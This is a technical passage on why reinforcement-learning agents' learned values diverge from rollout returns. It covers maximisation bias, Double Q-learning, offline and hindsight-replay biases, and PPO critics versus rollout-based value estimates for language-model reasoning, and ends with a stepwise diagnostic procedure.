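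$$\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x\cdot 5\,\varphi(x)\,\Phi(x)^4\,dx \approx 1.16.$$

This overestimate, called the maximisation bias, grows with the number of actions, from 0.56 for two actions to 1.82 for the 18 joystick actions in the Atari games.

Suppose the delivery robot can choose among five bridges, each with a true value of 7, and its estimates have errors of this size. It takes the bridge with the luckiest record, whose learned value averages 8.16, while rollouts across it average 7. The choice does no harm because the bridges are equally good, but the learned value is on average 1.16 too high. A belief map that accounts for a value of 8.16 would put the chosen bridge's failure rate at about 6 per cent instead of 10.

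The bias is smaller when one action is clearly better than the rest. With one bridge worth 7, a road worth 6 and the same errors, the larger estimate averages 7.20. If the road were worth 0, its estimate would almost never be the larger one, and the average would be very close to 7.

The largest value estimate can be too high even when the errors aren't random. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015) prove that if $m$ actions are equally good, and the errors in their estimated values add up to zero and have a mean square of $C$, the largest estimate is at least $\sqrt{C/(m-1)}$ too high. For five actions and $C = 1$, this minimum is 0.5, reached when four estimates are 0.5 too high and one is 2 too low.

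They also fitted polynomial curves to the exact values of ten equally good actions, leaving out different points for each action. Although the data contained no noise, the highest of the ten curves at each point was almost always above the true value. A more flexible polynomial passed through all the points it was fitted to but was less accurate between them. Neural networks are similarly flexible, so they can overestimate values even in a game with no randomness.

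### How the error travels backwards

Q-learning uses the largest estimate in its target, so the error spreads to earlier states. In a long corridor of states, each with five actions that earn 0 and lead to the next state, every true value is 0 and every rollout returns 0. At the last state, however, the largest estimate averages 1.16. With a discount factor of 0.99, the targets one state earlier average 1.15. If the estimates there have new errors of the same size, the largest averages 1.15 + 1.16 = 2.31. At the tenth state from the end it averages 11.1, and in an endless corridor it would approach 1.16/(1 − 0.99) = 116.

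The corridor is a worst case, because all its actions are equally good and the errors never shrink. When values are stored in a table, averaging over more experience reduces such errors, but slowly. *ADDQ* (2025) proves this for a simple choice among $k$ actions whose rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$. If the step size is one divided by the number of visits, the expected overestimate after $n$ episodes is at least on the order of $\sigma\sqrt{k\log k}/\sqrt{n}$, so making this bound ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many episodes.

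Noise in the Q-values causes the bias when the learning target takes the largest of them. *Gradual Transition from Bellman Optimality Operator to Bellman Operator* (2025) describes an experiment that added zero-mean random noise to the Q-values in the target. Q-learning, which takes the largest value, settled on values above the true optimum. The noise made very little difference to SARSA-style learning, whose target averages over the policy's actions.

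### Choosing with one estimate and evaluating with another

Maximisation bias arises because the same errors determine which action looks best and how good it looks. Double Q-learning, which Hado van Hasselt proposed in 2010, uses two tables to separate these steps. After each transition, the agent picks one table at random to update. If it picks $Q_1$, the rule is

$$Q_1(s_t,a_t) \leftarrow Q_1(s_t,a_t) + \alpha\left[\,r_{t+1} + \gamma\, Q_2\big(s_{t+1},\arg\max_a Q_1(s_{t+1},a)\big) - Q_1(s_t,a_t)\right].$$

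$Q_1$ chooses the next action and $Q_2$ supplies its value. When the agent updates $Q_2$, the tables swap roles.

If five actions are all worth 0, $Q_1$ still selects the one with the most positive error. But $Q_2$ was trained on different experience, so its error for that action is as likely to be negative as positive, and the target averages 0.

When the actions differ in value, the method overcorrects. If the estimates for the bridge and the road have errors of standard deviation 1, $Q_1$ ranks the road first 24 per cent of the time. $Q_2$ then gives an unbiased estimate of the road's value instead of the bridge's. The target therefore averages 0.76 × 7 + 0.24 × 6 = 6.76, which is below the bridge's true value of 7.

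An agent with more actions to choose from has more ways to choose wrongly. *Revisiting Overestimation Bias Problem of Q-learning* (2026) tested several methods with large numbers of actions. Double Q-learning and a related method that uses more than two estimates produced values that were too low, while the other existing methods produced values that were too high. The paper's own method came very close to the true value after 10,000 training steps. However, adjusting one of its settings can move the bias from negative to positive, and checking whether that setting is right requires a true value to compare with.

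In a textbook example by Sutton and Barto, the bias affects the agent's behaviour. Going right ends the episode with a reward of 0. Going left leads to a state with many actions, whose rewards average −0.1 but vary widely. An agent that has the correct values and acts at random one time in ten goes left 5 per cent of the time. Q-learning goes left far more often at first, because a few lucky rewards make it overestimate the value of going left.

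When *Analysis of approximate linear programming solution to Markov decision problem* (2025) repeated this test, Double Q-learning's rate of left choices also stayed slightly above 5 per cent. The paper attributes the excess to a remaining positive bias, but noisy estimates that are right on average would also sometimes favour the left, so the excess doesn't prove that the values are too high.

### Measured gaps in Atari games

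DQN, the deep Q-learning agent for Atari games, has no second table, but it keeps an older copy of its network. It computes targets with this copy, called the target network, so that they don't shift after every update. DQN uses the copy both to select the next action and to evaluate it. Van Hasselt and colleagues used the current network to select the action and the copy to evaluate it, and called the result Double DQN. Each time training refreshes the copy, the two networks are briefly identical and the rule is ordinary Q-learning again.

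They trained both agents on 49 games for 50 million steps per game. During training, they averaged the largest Q-value over test phases of 125,000 steps. They then ran the best version of each agent for several episodes and averaged its discounted returns from the states it visited. Compared with these returns, DQN's values were too high in all 49 games.

In Pong, the gap between DQN's learned values and the true values was small, and DQN still played perfectly. In Asterix and Wizard of Wor, the gap was so large that it had to be plotted on a logarithmic scale, and the agent's scores fell as its learned values rose. With DQN's clipped rewards and a discount factor of 0.99, no true value could exceed 100, so any learned value above that could be identified as wrong without rollouts.

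The comparison probably understates the worst gaps, because if an agent got worse during training, its final values are estimates for a worse policy than the one that produced the returns.

Double DQN's values were much closer to its returns than DQN's were. On a scale where random play scores 0 and a human player scores 100, the median score rose from 93.5 with DQN to 114.7 with Double DQN. Scores fell in some games, such as Centipede, where the score dropped from 63 to 21. A gap between values and returns need not by itself harm the policy, since the actions keep the same ranking if every value is 5 too high.

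These results are for early agents, but overestimation has persisted. In *Deep Double Q-learning*, Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025) measured Double DQN's overestimation on 57 Atari games, with five training runs per game. They subtracted the average return from the average Q-value over all completed episodes in each test phase, with the same clipping and discounting for both. At the end of training, Double DQN still overestimated in every game except Montezuma's Revenge, where it scored no points.

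The researchers then trained two value functions, as in the original Double Q-learning, and varied how much of the network they shared. Sharing all the hidden layers reduced the overestimate in 42 of the 57 games. Two entirely separate networks often produced underestimates. Training each function on its own store of experience lowered the values further.

More accurate values did not reliably lead to better play. The shared version scored 31 per cent higher than Double DQN on a combined measure, and the separate networks scored 23 per cent higher. The separate networks raised the score in Demon Attack from about 9,060 to 99,210, but lowered it in H.E.R.O. from about 27,160 to 13,600.

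This measure averages over many states, so overestimates in some can cancel underestimates in others. It also covers almost exclusively actions the agent prefers, so it provides little information about the foil in a contrastive question.

Overestimation also occurs in teams of agents. *QSIM* (2026) compares joint Q-values with actual discounted returns in battles from the strategy game StarCraft. With QMIX, a standard method, the overestimate grew during training. It was consistently smaller when the target used a weighted average over similar joint actions instead of the maximum.

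### Simulated robots and the cost of caution

A robot's motors can apply any force within a range, so the agent can't compare all its actions. DDPG, an actor–critic algorithm for such tasks, changes the actor in whichever direction raises the critic's value estimate. The actor therefore drifts towards actions whose values the critic overestimates, even though DDPG never takes an explicit maximum. The critic then bootstraps from its own value estimates for those actions.

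Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018), in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, measured overestimation in the critic's values on two simulated robots, the one-legged Hopper and the two-legged Walker2d. Over a million training steps, they compared the critic's average value in 10,000 states with the average discounted return of 1,000 episodes that followed the current policy from states in the agent's stored experience. The critic clearly overestimated the return on both robots. An actor–critic version of Double DQN did no better, because the policy changed so slowly that the current and older networks were nearly the same. Double Q-learning with two actors and two critics reduced the overestimate but didn't remove it.

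Their own algorithm, TD3, keeps two critics and uses the smaller of their two values in the target. This greatly reduced the overestimate, but it can lead to values that are too low. The size of the effect is easy to work out in the two small examples, if we assume that both estimates of each action have independent errors of standard deviation 1:

| How the target evaluates the next action | Average when five actions are worth 0 | Average when the bridge is worth 7 and the road 6 |
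|---|---|---|
| Q-learning: the largest estimate | 1.16 | 7.20 |
| Double Q-learning: the other table's estimate | 0 | 6.76 |
| TD3's rule: the smaller of the two estimates | −0.10 | 6.42 |

Fujimoto and colleagues accept this risk because a policy tends to avoid undervalued actions, so underestimates spread less than overestimates. How much the rule helps depends on the task. Without it, TD3's average return fell from 4,185 to 850 on Ant and from 3,305 to 1,837 on Hopper, but rose slightly on HalfCheetah, from 9,533 to 9,793.

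Underestimation has since become a research problem too. *Estimation Error Correction in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Deterministic Actor-Critic Methods* (2021), for example, aims to correct it in critics of this kind. But algorithms usually still need some safeguard against overestimation. *Distributional value gradients for stochastic environments* (2026) reports that its algorithm performed substantially worse without its safeguard of discarding the largest values in the target distribution.

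### Actions that nobody tried

If an agent that keeps acting overestimates the value of an untried action, it will eventually try the action, receive less reward than expected and lower the estimate. An agent that learns from a fixed dataset cannot correct its overestimates this way because it cannot try the action while learning.

Suppose the delivery robot learns from old records in which every trip used the bridge or the road, although the fork also has a ferry. Its network must still give the ferry a value, and might estimate 9 based on similar states and actions. The Q-learning target for leaving the depot is then 9, and the records contain no ferry trips that could correct it. The robot will take the ferry despite having no experience of ferries. Values learned from a small dataset can also be too low, as with the blackjack agent that expected to go bust.

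Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, call this extrapolation error. Besides missing actions, they mention two related causes. A few recorded crossings may give the wrong failure rate for the bridge, and a network that trains mostly on common actions may fit the rare ones poorly. These errors can make estimates too high or too low, but an agent that chooses the action with the highest estimate will favour actions whose values are overestimated.

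Their tests on Hopper used DDPG agents that never acted during training and learned only from data that another DDPG agent had collected:

- The first dataset contained everything a learning agent had experienced over a million steps, with a lot of random variation in its actions.
- For the second, the two agents trained side by side and learned from the same growing store of experience.
- The third contained a million steps by a trained expert.

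In all three cases, the agent that learned only from data did significantly worse than the agent that had collected the data, and its values were unstable or grew without limit. With expert data, it soon switched to actions the expert had not taken, because it had learned unrealistically high values for them.

Fujimoto and colleagues propose an algorithm called BCQ, which trains a second model to suggest actions like those in the data and lets the agent choose only among these, with small adjustments. BCQ's values stayed stable on all three datasets. They prove that in a deterministic environment with finitely many states, a policy's values contain no extrapolation error if the policy uses only recorded combinations of state and action. But accurate values don't guarantee an improvement. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) found that when all the data came from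 one policy, the existing algorithms for fixed datasets failed to outperform that policy.

### The passive learner

The side-by-side experiment is the most surprising of the three, since both agents had the same network design and the same data. *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) repeated it with DQN on 57 Atari games. An active agent played and learned, while a passive one learned from the same stream of experience without choosing any actions. The passive agent generally failed to learn to play adequately, a result the paper called the tandem effect.

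The two networks tended to give similar values to the actions that the active agent preferred, but agreed less on other actions. After 100 million steps, they favoured different actions in more than 75 per cent of states on average. The active agent would have tried any action it overrated and corrected the value, but the actions that the passive agent overrated might never occur in the data.

One way to explain an actor–critic agent is to train an additional value function on its records, but the new estimates may be little more than guesses for actions the agent rarely or never took. A customer who asks "why not the road?" needs the value of such an action. The problem can be missed because the actions the agent did take are the easiest to check, and the estimates for those may look reliable.

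### Values that are too low by design

If overestimates can't be corrected by trying actions, training can push the values down instead. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, add a penalty to the usual loss. The penalty lowers the values of actions the policy favours and raises the values of actions in the data. Let $y(a)$ be the usual target for an action in one state of a table, $\pi(a)$ the policy's probability of taking it and $\beta(a)$ its share of the data in that state. Minimising the new loss then gives

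$$Q(a) = y(a) - \alpha\left(\frac{\pi(a)}{\beta(a)}-1\right),$$

where $\alpha$ now sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose the robot's records are split evenly between the bridge and the road, the policy always takes the bridge, and $\alpha = 0.2$. The bridge's value falls from 7 to 6.8, and the road's rises from 6 to 6.2. Because the road is now overvalued, the paper's tighter guarantee applies to the policy's average value in each state, not to the value of each action. If the penalty is strong enough, this average is, with high probability, no higher than the true value.

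The method, CQL, can greatly change behaviour. On a scale where an expert scores 100, an ordinary actor–critic algorithm trained on expert Hopper data scored 0.7, simple imitation of the data scored 109.0 and CQL scored 109.9. Kumar and colleagues also compared each method's average predicted value with the discounted return its policy actually obtained. CQL's predictions were too low in all three tasks they tested, while the other methods tended to overestimate, including some that took the lowest value from a group of networks.

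*Conservative Bayesian Model-Based Value Expansion for Offline Policy Optimization* (2022) reports a similar comparison for CQL and its own method, CBOP. The researchers picked random states from three Hopper datasets, ran the learned policy from them until the episode ended, and subtracted the discounted return from the predicted value.

| Source of the data | CQL, average gap | CQL, highest gap | CBOP, average gap | CBOP, highest gap |
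|---|---|---|---|---|
| A partly trained policy | −61.84 | −3.20 | −55.83 | −16.21 |
| The training history of such a policy | −142.89 | −28.73 | −172.45 | −39.45 |
| A partly trained policy and an expert | −79.67 | −5.16 | −114.39 | −11.24 |

Even the highest gaps are negative. On the last two datasets, CBOP's predictions were further below the returns than CQL's, yet its policies performed significantly better. Training an agent like this should produce a large negative gap, so the gap isn't evidence that the environment has become easier or that the simulator overestimates returns.

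Too much pessimism can still do harm if it makes good actions look worse than they are. In *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Oh (2026) use targets that span several recorded steps instead of one. This brings the learned values closer to those of the policy that collected the data. They report that their method reduces excessive pessimism and performs better than methods with one-step targets.

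### States at the edge of the simulation

Another way to get more training data from a fixed dataset is to learn a world model from it and train the agent on simulated experience. Model errors grow with the length of a rollout, so developers usually keep rollouts short, starting them from recorded states and stopping after a few steps. The agent learns from each simulated transition by bootstrapping.

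Short runs can also cause errors in learned values. Suppose every run lasts five steps, from $s_0$ to $s_5$. The agent updates its values for the actions taken in $s_0$ to $s_4$, and the last of these updates uses the value of $s_5$. If $s_5$ appears only at the end of runs and isn't in the recorded data, the agent never updates the value of $s_5$ itself. *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls such states edge-of-reach states. Their values are untrained network outputs, and the agent favours actions that lead to the states with the highest ones. Bootstrapping then carries the error back to the states that the agent does train on.

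Existing remedies for the failures of such agents penalise the agent for going where its world model seems unreliable, because researchers had generally blamed the failures on model errors. When the paper tested these methods with the true dynamics in place of the learned model, they failed completely in most environments, so model errors can't be the only problem. A perfect model leaves the penalties nothing to act on, so they don't keep the untrained values low.

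In this case the learned values are badly wrong even though the simulator is exact. A rollout to the end of the episode would reveal the error, but one that stops early and adds a stored value would not.

### Failures relabelled as successes

Some agents learn to reach many goals and receive the goal as an input along with the state. If the only reward comes from reaching the goal, an untrained agent may fail thousands of times before it gets one. Hindsight experience replay, which Andrychowicz and colleagues introduced in 2017, lets the agent learn from these failures. If a robot was supposed to deliver to address A but ended up at B, the program stores the trip a second time with B as the goal, so the second copy counts as a success.

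This biases the values when outcomes depend partly on chance. Suppose a faulty sorting belt sends each parcel to A or B with equal probability, whatever its label. A parcel earns 1 if it reaches the right address and 0 otherwise, so the true value of using the belt is 0.5. The robot puts 200 parcels on the belt, 100 for each address.

1. Of the 100 parcels for A, 50 arrive there. The original records with goal A therefore contain 50 successes and 50 failures.
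2. Of all 200 parcels, 100 arrive at A, including 50 that were meant for B. Relabelling adds 100 records with goal A, all of them successes.
3. In total, 150 of the 200 records with goal A are successes, so the learned value of the belt approaches 0.75.

If a courier offered a guaranteed reward of 0.6, the robot should use the courier, but it would choose the belt because its learned value is 0.75. Rollouts of that choice would average 0.5, which is 0.25 below the learned value. If the robot learned only from relabelled records, the belt's learned value would be 1.

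Each relabelled record is accurate about where its parcel went, but choosing the goal after seeing the outcome introduces bias, because parcels that went to B never appear in the relabelled records as failures to reach A. *Universal Value Density Estimation for Imitation Learning and Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2020) likewise attributes the bias to the learning rule requiring outcomes as the environment produces them, which hindsight records don't provide.

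*Unbiased Methods for Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proves that hindsight replay can overestimate an action's value in a random environment, and that an agent can learn to choose that action every time. It also proves that the method is unbiased in deterministic environments. If the belt always sent parcels to A, a relabelled record of a parcel arriving at A would correctly describe what the belt does when the goal is A. This fits the method's good results with simulated robots, where an action's outcome usually involves little or no chance.

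Giving the records different weights can correct the bias. In the example, counting each success one third as much as each failure reduces the 150 successes to the equivalent of 50, which restores the value of 0.5. *USHER* (2022) derives an unbiased weighting for the general case and reports higher success rates than ordinary hindsight replay in a range of random environments. It does not determine whether hindsight replay also introduces a bias when data is limited.

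## Language models: restarting from a partial answer

Rollouts can measure the error in a learned value only if the simulator matches the training environment and can start from the state in question. Both conditions are hard to meet for a physical robot, but they take almost no effort to meet for a language model that answers a question without outside help.

### The text is the state

*VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) treats a language model's writing as a Markov decision process. The state is the question plus everything written so far, the action is the next token (a word or piece of a word), and the environment only appends that token to the text. Feeding the question and partial answer back into the model restores the state.

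In mathematics problems, the reward is usually 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, with no discounting. The true value of a partial answer is then the probability that the model will reach the correct answer from there.

Without tools or users, the model produces the whole continuation itself, so there is no simulator error, and the environment can't have changed since training. If the sampling settings and the reward haven't changed either, the learning error and the sampling error are the only two of the five terms in the value gap that remain.

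Kazemnejad and colleagues trained their models at a sampling temperature of 0.6 and tested them at 0.35. A lower temperature makes a model favour its most probable tokens more strongly, so sampling continuations at 0.35 would estimate the value of a different policy from the one that generated the training data.

Length limits can also create a gap between the critic's value and the rollout average. Suppose 40 per cent of continuations hit the limit and count as failures, and 75 per cent of the rest are correct. A critic trained only on completed answers would give a value of 0.75, which is right for those answers, but rollouts would average 0.45 because they include the answers that hit the limit. Zhou, Mang and colleagues (2026), in *EasyPPO*, warn against leaving those answers out and train the critic on all of them, complete or not.

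### Counting correct continuations

To estimate the value of a partial solution, one cuts the solution off after a step, has the model write $K$ continuations from there, and computes the fraction that reach the correct final answer.

Repeating this after the next step shows how much that step changed the chance of success. In one of Kazemnejad and colleagues' examples, $f(x) = 2x-3$ and $g(f(x)) = 5-4x$, and the model must find $g(4)$. It should solve $f(x) = 4$, but it calculates $f(4)$ instead, and the estimated chance of a correct answer drops by 0.6 at that step.

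If the true rate is $p$, the standard error of an estimate from $K$ samples is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/K}$. With a true rate of 0.5 and 100 samples, that is 0.05, and the difference between two such estimates has a standard error of 0.07. So 100 samples per cut are too few to reliably detect a step that raises the chance of success from 0.5 to 0.6. In another example, the estimate fell by 0.3 when the model rewrote 2 as 14/7, then rose by 0.4 at the next line, although neither line contained a mistake or an important idea. With nine samples per cut, the standard error of a difference can be as high as 0.24, so chance alone could produce such swings.

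### A critic that could not rank the next step

Kazemnejad and colleagues used this procedure to check the critic in PPO, an actor–critic algorithm widely used to train language models. The critic is usually a second copy of the language model, changed to output a number instead of a token. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics, then compared the critic's learned values with the results of 256 continuations from each step.

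The critic did well on a standard measure, with its predictions explaining between 70 and 90 per cent of the variance in the values across the tasks. But for most of training, it was little better than chance at picking the best of five possible next steps sampled from the same point. Noise in the 256 reference samples can't be the main reason, because estimates from a few continuations per step picked the best one with high accuracy.

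The two results are compatible. Suppose half the problems are easy, with values around 0.9, and half are hard, with values around 0.1. Within each solution, good and bad steps move the value up or down by 0.1. A critic that outputs 0.9 for every easy problem and 0.1 for every hard one then explains 94 per cent of the variance, but it can't distinguish a good step from a bad one.

The critic's errors also grew towards the end of a solution. Kazemnejad and colleagues suspect that the critic memorised typical openings but could not do the same for later steps, which vary too much. The rollout estimates became more accurate in later steps, where the outcome was more certain.

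They also counted how often a prediction came within 0.05 of the reference. The critic's share rose to 65 per cent during training, compared with 70 to 90 per cent for the rollout estimates. The rollout shares understate how noisy small batches are. With nine continuations, the closest estimates to 0.5 are 4/9 and 5/9, and both miss by more than 0.05. The high share must therefore come largely from steps where success or failure was already almost certain.

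The paper's method, VinePPO, removes the critic and instead estimates values from nine continuations per step of an answer. It reached higher test accuracy than PPO with both models and on both sets of problems. On the competition problems, each training step took 583 seconds instead of 312 for the larger model, and 380 instead of 80 for the smaller one. VinePPO still reached PPO's best accuracy about 1.5 times faster overall with the larger model and 3 times faster with the smaller, because it needed far fewer training steps. The two methods differed only in how they estimated values, so the critic's errors had been limiting PPO's training.

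### Why critics fail on long answers

Those answers had at most 1,024 tokens. Models that reason at length before answering write many times more. In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) found that training such a model with ordinary PPO lowered its accuracy. Its answers also became much shorter soon after training began.

The first of the two causes they identify is the critic's starting point. Developers often initialise the critic from a reward model, which has learned to score finished answers and gives unfinished ones low scores. The critic's values therefore rise as an answer gets longer, even if the chance of success stays the same. PPO credits each rise to the latest token. These false gains add up most for early tokens, so the model learns to favour them and stops sooner.

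The second cause is bootstrapping. A setting called $\lambda$ controls how much the critic's targets depend on its own later estimates. At $\lambda = 1$, the target is the final result. At the common setting of 0.95, the weight of the final reward falls by 5 per cent per token, which leaves 0.6 per cent after 100 tokens. In an answer of several thousand tokens, the early values hardly depend on whether the answer was right.

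Yuan and colleagues first trained the critic on answers from a fixed model, then kept $\lambda = 1$ for the critic while using a lower $\lambda$ for the policy. The score on problems from a difficult American school competition rose from 5.6 to 49.0. Changes to the critic therefore mattered a great deal for training, but the score doesn't measure how close the critic's values were to the true ones.

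Later work suggests that learned values can remain very inaccurate even without bootstrapping. Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, cut 64 answers at 19 points each and sampled 128 to 256 continuations from every cut. The true chance of success often jumped or fell sharply between neighbouring cuts, while the critic's values barely changed. The researchers call this value flattening.

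One explanation they offer is that every token in an answer has the same target, the final result $R$. For an answer whose tokens have the learned values $v_1,\dots,v_T$, with average $\bar v$, the critic's mean squared error is

$$\operatorname{Var}(v_1,\dots,v_T) + (R-\bar v)^2.$$

The first term is the variance of the values within the answer, so training penalises any variation.

The formula alone doesn't prove that the critic's values must end up flat. Suppose the model finds the key idea in two attempts out of nine, succeeds 90 per cent of the time when it does, and otherwise always fails. Before the model finds the idea, the true value is 0.2. Moving the early estimate towards 0.9 would flatten the values in the two attempts that find the idea, but it would increase the error in the other seven. Over all attempts, 0.2 is the best prediction, and a table with enough data would learn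 it. A network rarely trains on the same long text twice, so it has to generalise from similar texts. According to Li and colleagues' second explanation, neighbouring states share almost all of their text and produce nearly the same updates, which pull their values together.

The remedy is to train the critic at only a few points in each answer, normally 30, 60 and 90 per cent of the way through. The critic's squared error against the sampled values fell there by 36, 11 and 21 per cent. Average accuracy on seven mathematics tests rose from 37.6 to 45.6 per cent for a model with 4 billion parameters and from 48.5 to 50.5 per cent for one with 8 billion. Using fewer points is not enough on its own, since training at three random points gave the smaller model an average of only 36.6 per cent.

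### The case for keeping critics

Many developers have dropped the critic. The best-known alternative, GRPO, samples several answers to each question and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. This average estimates value from rollouts, but only at the start of the answer, so every token in an answer gets the same credit, including those in a step that made the answer wrong.

Defenders of critics argue that the failures come from poor design. Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026), in *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, found that a standard critic predicted values below 0 or above 1, which are impossible when the value is a probability. They restricted the output to that range, trained the critic on final results and stopped rescaling the policy's training signal in each batch. For the same total number of answers, their method with one answer per question matched or beat a method that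 used groups of 16.

A bad critic can also pass the routine check of how much variance it explains in its targets. When the targets included the critic's own earlier estimates, it soon explained almost all of their variance, yet training remained unstable. Matching such targets is weak evidence that a critic predicts real outcomes well.

Two other papers attribute the problem to the critic's architecture. *Let Credit Follow Computation* (2026) suggests that conventional critics represent the preceding text in a way that doesn't match how the policy uses it. *Bringing Value Models Back* argues that some value functions are too complex for a network to compute in a single pass. This is plausible for mathematics, where judging whether a half-finished proof will succeed may require working through much of the rest, as a rollout does.

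Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026) found no overall winner in the broadest comparison so far, *To Critic Or Not To Critic*. It covered more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models, and varied the number of answers per update. In mathematics, the best version with a critic beat GRPO by 1.9 to 2.7 points at 4 and 16 answers per update, but GRPO was level or ahead at 1,024 or more. For agents that carry out command-line tasks, critics led by up to 5.9 points at 128 and 512 answers, and the methods tied at 2,048. The agent results come from one training run per setting.

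A critic with inaccurate values can still be useful in training, because it reduces noise when answers are scarce, but that doesn't make it a good source of explanations. The finished model doesn't use the critic when it writes, and a model trained with GRPO never had one. Someone could train a critic for such a model afterwards, as Yuan and colleagues did for a fixed model, but rollouts from a partial answer estimate that answer's value directly.

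### Which sentence decided the answer

In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) use rollouts to explain answers. They took ten hard mathematics problems that a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model solved between 25 and 75 per cent of the time, and chose one correct and one incorrect solution to each. The solutions averaged 144 sentences. For each sentence, they sampled 100 continuations that kept it and 100 that started just before it, so that the model could write something else.

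The model often writes much the same sentence again, which reveals little about the sentence's effect. They therefore keep only the runs in which the new sentence $T_i$ differs in meaning from the original $S_i$. The importance of $S_i$ is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,p(A'\mid T_i \not\approx S_i)\,\big\|\,p(A)\,\big],$$

where $A$ is the final answer with the original sentence and $A'$ the final answer with a different one. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is 0 if both sets of answers have the same distribution and grows as they differ. It also counts a shift from one wrong answer to another, which leaves the value unchanged. If only ten of the 100 runs contain a different sentence, the estimate rests on ten runs, and a share near 0.5 has a standard error of 0.16.

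In one problem, the model must find how many binary digits the hexadecimal number 66666 has. It first counts five hexadecimal digits at four bits each, which suggests 20. The estimated chance of a correct answer falls steadily until sentence 13, where the model decides to convert the number to decimal first, and then rises sharply. The conversion gives 419,430, which leads to the correct answer, 19. The answer is 19 rather than 20 because the first hexadecimal digit, 6, needs only three bits.

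An older method interrupts the model after each sentence and forces it to answer at once. It misses the importance of sentence 13 because the model has not yet done the calculation. Across all the solutions, forced answers changed most after calculations, while resampling gave more weight to sentences that set a plan or reconsidered an earlier step. Of the two methods, only resampling corresponds to the value of a partial answer, because it measures where the text is likely to lead, while forced answers measure what the model can already answer.

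Replacing a single sentence can still understate its importance. *Thought Branches* (2025) reports that reasoning models often bring a deleted idea back a few sentences later, as the simulated cars in COViz returned to their lane after one forced move. The paper instead compares the original with runs in which the idea never reappears.

### What a continuation leaves out

Continuations show what a partial answer leads to, but not which internal computation produced it. The model would continue the same way if someone else had written the first 13 sentences. The answer may also be fixed before the model writes the supporting calculation, so the written reasons may not be what determined it.

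Bogdan and colleagues also blocked the model's attention to one sentence at a time, so that later text could not draw on that sentence directly, and measured how the model's predictions for later sentences changed. The results agreed weakly with resampling in 19 of the 20 solutions, with an average rank correlation of 0.20. Some disagreement is expected, because resampling also includes indirect effects and blocking attention puts the model in a condition absent from its training.

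Simulator error can return when a language model uses tools. Wei and colleagues trained command-line agents that could take up to 64 turns and were rewarded according to hidden tests of the computer's final state. Restarting such an agent at turn 30 requires restoring its files and running programs as well as the text. In a fresh copy of the computer, a file that the agent deleted at turn 20 would still be there, even though the transcript shows the deletion. Web pages may also have changed since the original run, and a person who took part in a conversation can't be reset. A second language model could play that person, but the estimated value would then depend on how well it imitates them.

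The other limit is computation. An answer twice as long has about twice as many sentences to cut at, and each continuation is about twice as long, so resampling every sentence takes four times as many tokens. The solutions in *Thought Anchors* averaged 4,208 tokens. If continuations are as long as the text they replace, generating 100 from each sentence takes about 30 million tokens per solution. Kazemnejad and colleagues generated up to 30,000 tokens per second with a 7-billion-parameter model on eight high-end processors. At that speed, one solution would take 17 minutes. Wei and colleagues allowed their agents 65,536 tokens, and the same analysis at that length would take about 7 billion tokens and almost three days, not counting the time spent waiting for tools.

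## How to tell which is at fault

The delivery robot's learned value for the bridge is 7 and its rollouts average 1. A safe crossing earns 10 and a failure costs 20. These numbers fit at least four different worlds:

- Unlucky batch: the bridge fails one time in ten in training, in use and in the simulator, but the team ran only ten rollouts and three of them failed. About 7 per cent of such batches contain three or more failures.
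- Wrong simulator: the real bridge fails one time in ten, as it did in training, but the simulated one fails three times in ten.
- Changed bridge: the bridge failed one time in ten in training and now fails three times in ten, which the simulator reproduces correctly.
- Learning error: the bridge has always failed three times in ten, and the robot never learned this.

In the first two worlds the robot is right to take the bridge, which is worth one point more than the road. In the other two, the road is better by five points. Three checks tell the worlds apart (the figures ignore small chance errors):

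| World | Average of 1,000 new rollouts | Failure rate in recent records | Failure rate in the simulator | Average of rollouts on the training bridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlucky batch | 7 | 10% | 10% | 7 |
| Wrong simulator | 1 | 10% | 30% | 7 |
| Changed bridge | 1 | 30% | 30% | 7 |
| Learning error | 1 | 30% | 30% | 1 |

### The tests in order

For agents in general, the checks take five steps, starting with the one that takes the least work. The steps remove the five terms of the value gap from last to first.

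1. Put both numbers on one scale. The rollouts must use the same rewards, discount factor and rule for ending an episode as training did. This requires only the training settings.
2. Add rollouts until the interval around their mean is narrow. This requires only computing time.
3. Replay recorded actions in the simulator and compare the resulting states with the recorded ones. This requires records of the agent in real use and a simulator that can start from the recorded states.
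4. Repeat the rollouts under training conditions, first with the present policy and then with the policy whose value training estimated. This requires a copy of the training environment, including its starting states and any other players, and the exploration settings.
5. Attribute what remains to learning. This requires no new data, but any mistake in the earlier steps ends up here.

With three failures in ten rollouts, a rough 95 per cent interval for the mean runs from −8 to 10, which includes the learned value of 7. After 1,000 rollouts, the interval is about 6.4 to 7.6 if the first ten were just unlucky, and 0.1 to 1.9 otherwise. The team should fix the number of rollouts in advance and leave out the ten that prompted the check. Someone who checks after every rollout and stops as soon as the interval excludes 7 will report a gap too often.

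If the robot was trained in a simulator and the team kept a copy, the team can run the fourth test first. That simulator is the training environment, so by definition it has no simulator error. If the mean there is 1, the learning error is 6, even if the real bridge has changed since training.

Retraining the robot several times with different random numbers can check the fifth step. If the learned values scatter around 1, the original 7 was due to chance, but if they all end up near 7, the training method is biased. Chance is a serious possibility because, with a constant step size of 0.1, the estimate for a bridge that fails three times in ten keeps fluctuating with a standard deviation of about 3.2, so 7 is less than two standard deviations above the true value.

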